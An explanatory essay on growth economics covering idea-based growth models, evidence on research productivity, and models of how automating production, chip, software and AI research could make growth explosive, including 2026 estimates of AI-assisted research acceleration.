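In the late 1990s several economists, including Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young and Peter Howitt, proposed a way to remove the strong scale effect without making growth depend on population. They assumed that a larger economy has more products and that researchers spread out among them. In their models, each product improves at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it.

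If 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, each product has 10 researchers. When the population doubles, 2,000 researchers work on 200 products, so each product still has 10 and the growth rate does not change. But a subsidy that raises the number of researchers per product from 10 to 15 permanently raises the growth rate by half. Policy can therefore still change long-run growth, as in Romer's model, and the flat growth of the twentieth century is consistent with the rising number of researchers.

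This was the main reason Bloom and colleagues looked at single products. If the theory were right, research productivity should have stayed steady within each product even as it fell for the economy as a whole, but in their cases it fell within products too. Research effort also rose and its productivity fell within the average firm, which makes it harder to argue that corn or computer chips are really groups of products whose number has also grown. These results count against the simplest versions of the theory, but new products may still absorb some of the additional researchers while ideas also get harder to find.

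### Are ideas the problem?

All of these estimates infer the number of ideas from growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that growth also depends on regulation, competition and how quickly ideas spread. If any of these holds growth back while research spending rises, the method attributes the shortfall to β. If β is free to vary, the method can fit any sector or period, which makes it hard to refute.

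Fort and colleagues counted patents, using census records on American firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending, adjusted for inflation, rose. Citations per dollar also rose, as did the number per dollar of "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Within individual firms, a doubling of research spending went with about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 39 percent more by the 2010s. The link between patents and growth also strengthened. An extra 10 percentage points of growth in a firm's stock of patents went with 1.2 points of extra growth in sales per worker over five years at the start of the period, and 3.7 points at the end. But the growth common to all these firms, regardless of their patenting, fell after the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's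 ideas.

Patents are an imperfect measure, since companies keep many ideas secret, and the estimates are correlations. The results are also less direct evidence about β than the paper's title suggests. Bloom and colleagues asked how many researchers it takes to raise A by 1 percent, whereas patents per dollar measure how much it costs to find one more idea. If A is the number of ideas and β is below 1, each researcher finds more ideas as A grows. Rising patents per dollar are therefore evidence against a β of 3, but not against one of 0.5. Fort and colleagues recognise that more patents each year need not mean faster percentage growth in the total stock of patents, but they find that the stock's growth rate also rose over the period.

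With a β of 0.5, research effort that grows by 1 percent a year would sustain 2 percent annual growth in ideas, six times the rate with a β of 3. But if the problem is how ideas spread, faster growth in ideas would not guarantee faster growth in income.

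## AI as capital that produces ideas, 2017 to 2026

If ideas get harder to find, growth lasts only as long as research effort keeps growing, and that effort has mostly come from people. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked what would happen if capital could do research too. Higher output would pay for more machines, which would produce new ideas, which would raise output again. This would restore the feedback loop that population supplied in Kremer's model, regardless of birth rates.

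Their paper treated AI as another stage in the long history of automation. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) summarise the paper's argument that growth could become explosive if AI took over all the work of producing both goods and ideas, but that bottlenecks might hold growth back. Economists have since tried to work out how much automation explosive growth would require, and how long the remaining human tasks would delay it.

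### Nonrival software, rival chips

Romer counted human skill as a rival input. A trained AI model, however, is a file of numbers, and a second computer can run a copy without further training. The model's skill is therefore nonrival, like a design, although the chips that run it are rival.

Romer's replication argument also applies to AI. Twice as many chips running the same model do twice as much work. If engineers also halve the computation the model needs for each task, the doubled stock of chips does four times as much work. Chip designs are nonrival too, so making all the chips to a new design that is twice as fast would raise the total to eight times the original. The amount of AI work is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the efficiency of the software.

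An AI developer faces the same problem as Romer's disk-drive company. If the developer charged only enough to cover chips and electricity, it would have nothing left to pay for training the model. It can avoid this by keeping the model on its own servers and selling access, which makes a nonrival good excludable.

### How much automation is enough

Let s be the share of income that goes to labour before automation. (In Solow's model, s was the saving rate.) Output is then A × K^(1−s) × L^s. Suppose that machines take over a share f_Y of the tasks that workers do in production. Capital's exponent rises by s × f_Y and labour's falls by the same amount:

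Y = A × K^(1−s+s×f_Y) × L^(s×(1−f_Y)).

If machines also take over a share f_A of research, and research uses constant fractions of the economy's capital and labour, then

growth rate of A = θ × K^f_A × L^(1−f_A) × A^(−β).

If A doubles while the number of people stays fixed, output rises at once, people invest part of the increase, and the extra capital raises output further. If they always invest the same share, output and capital both end up 2^(1/(s×(1−f_Y))) times as large. With s at 0.6 and no automation in production, that is about 3.2 times. If machines do all the research, research effort also rises 3.2 times. But with a β of 3.1, close to the estimate for the whole economy, A needs 2^3.1, or 8.6, times as much research effort to keep growing at the same rate after it doubles. Its growth rate therefore falls to about 37 percent of its earlier level, and the loop fades out.

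Growth speeds up only if f_A/(s × (1−f_Y)) is greater than β, which is the same as

f_Y + f_A/(s × β) > 1.

Automating all research and no production gives 1/(0.6 × 3.1), or 0.54, well short of the required 1. Machines would also have to take over 46 percent of production tasks. If automation advanced equally in research and production, they would have to take over 65 percent of the tasks in each.

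Automating production matters because it frees capital from Solow's diminishing returns. If machines did every task, output would be A × K, and twice as many machines would produce twice as much without any workers. If A were 0.5, so that each unit of capital produced half a unit of output a year, and people invested 20 percent of output, capital would grow by 10 percent a year for ever, ignoring wear and tear. New ideas would raise that rate, since each doubling of A would double it. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek draw the same distinction in a review of this literature, between AI in production, which lets capital replicate itself, and AI in research, which lets capital improve itself.

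### Adding software and chips

The condition above uses one β for all research, although ideas for better chips have been far easier to find than ideas in general. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Software and chips matter most in this model because progress in either increases the amount of AI work available to every sector.

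With a β of 0.2, the chip industry needs 1.15 times as much research effort after each doubling of performance to keep up its pace. If AI does 20 percent of that research, doubling chip speed doubles the amount of AI work and raises total research effort by a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15. The industry could then keep up its pace without hiring anyone, and with any more automation it would accelerate. For software, β is around 1, so each doubling of efficiency requires twice the research effort. If AI did all software research, each doubling of efficiency would also double that effort, so software on its own would be near the threshold for acceleration.

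In the full condition, software research and chip research each contribute their automated share divided by their own β. For other research, the divisor is still s × β, because its ideas add to AI work only by raising output and investment. Growth is explosive if the sum of these contributions and f_Y is greater than 1.

| Where AI does the work | AI does everything | AI does 13.3% everywhere | AI does all software research and 5% elsewhere |
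|---|---|---|---|
| Software research (β = 1) | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Chip research (β = 0.2) | 5.00 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Other research (β = 3.1) | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Production | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Total | 7.54 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Davidson and colleagues put the threshold at about 13 percent automation in every sector, or 20 percent in chip research alone. In their simulation, which they calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth became infinite within six years when all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors were automated.

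Most of the 13 percent result comes from chips. That result depends on chip research continuing to yield as much as it has since 1971, even as transistors approach physical limits. If β for chips were 0.4, the thresholds would rise to about 20 percent everywhere and 40 percent for chip research alone. The six-year figure also depends on AI already doing all the research on software.

### Weak links

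Because these equations multiply inputs together, they imply that enough AI work can make up for a shortage of any kind of human work, and that infinite output of a single task makes total output infinite. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that production is more like a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

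Jones's main example is software, which makes up about 2 percent of GDP. If a job takes 100 hours, 2 of them spent on software, instantaneous software would cut it to 98 hours, and a team could complete about 2 percent more jobs in the same time. So with unlimited software the economy would be only about 2 percent richer.

The 2 percent figure assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. This elasticity measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the elasticity is e and the automated tasks account for a share c of costs, unlimited output of those tasks multiplies GDP by (1/(1−c))^(e/(1−e)). Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which makes the gain even smaller. Their second case is cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. They put it at a third of GDP.

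| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The results for cognitive work depend heavily on the elasticity, and nobody has observed an economy with unlimited cognitive work. The calculation also holds everything else fixed, including the number of people in other jobs. If all the displaced workers moved into the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48 percent rather than 19 percent. The calculation also excludes any new ideas the AI might find.

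Jones and Tonetti's full model does include them. In it, AI gradually automates both production and research, with β set to 3 and the elasticity to 0.3. They ran one version in which machines improve relative to people as fast as they have in American business since 1950, and another in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

At the slower speed, growth in the March 2026 version of the paper rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is just 13 percent higher than under constant growth. The updated figures Jones presented in May are about a tenth of a percentage point higher. At the faster speed, growth in the May figures starts at 4.7 percent and climbs to 13 percent, which it reaches in 2040 according to the blog Bayesian Investor (2026). Even in the March version, where growth at this speed was somewhat slower,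 income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

That exception matters a great deal in the long run. If people always had to do 5 percent of tasks, and machines became infinitely productive at the rest, output would rise about 3.6-fold. After that, it could grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks, a rate that Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. They suggest that people may go on running kindergarten classes or rewiring old buildings for decades. But at the slower speed, growth follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether or not such tasks eventually disappear.

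Jones and Tonetti also calculate the strength of the loop, which again has to exceed 1 for growth to explode with a constant population. They get 0.95 at the slower speed and 2.06 at the faster one. Even at 0.95, population growth of 1 percent would eventually produce growth of 19 percent a year, but the economy approaches that rate very slowly. In their model, weak links delay the acceleration more than they prevent it.

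The historical estimates behind both speeds are fragile. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each task was over time, a method they call "heroic". By their estimates, machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

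Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. When tasks are weak links, the ones that machines do become cheap and make up a shrinking share of costs, so further progress in them adds less and less. Computers, for example, have stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent of American GDP since 1985, despite enormous gains in performance. But if machines keep taking over new tasks quickly enough, their share of costs need not shrink, and the loop keeps its strength. Jones and Tonetti's faster case works the same way. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly machines will take over the remaining human tasks. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because of earlier automation. Evidence from the decades before AI could do research cannot settle the disagreement.

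### Measuring the loop in AI research

More direct evidence comes from AI companies, where AI already helps improve AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

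They assumed that software efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year, which implies a β of 1. Each doubling of efficiency then requires a doubling of research effort to keep up the pace. Across past models, a doubling of efficiency has corresponded to about 4.5 points on the index. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which takes a gain of about 15 percent per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the switch would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

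Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, but by April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and at that rate doubling software efficiency multiplies research effort by only 1.5.

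The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions and covers only part of the research process. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point appears to be rising, so the recent figure could be closer to the threshold. A shortage of computing power for experiments could lower it again.

The AI evaluation group METR, where Cunningham works, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed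 about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Even if AI assistance doubles the speed of research, the loop may not have passed the threshold, because each further improvement may still add too little to keep progress accelerating.

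Both studies also measure AI's capability, not GDP. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could improve rapidly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making software more efficient, without improving as much at the wider range of work in the economy. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, published in 2026, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.
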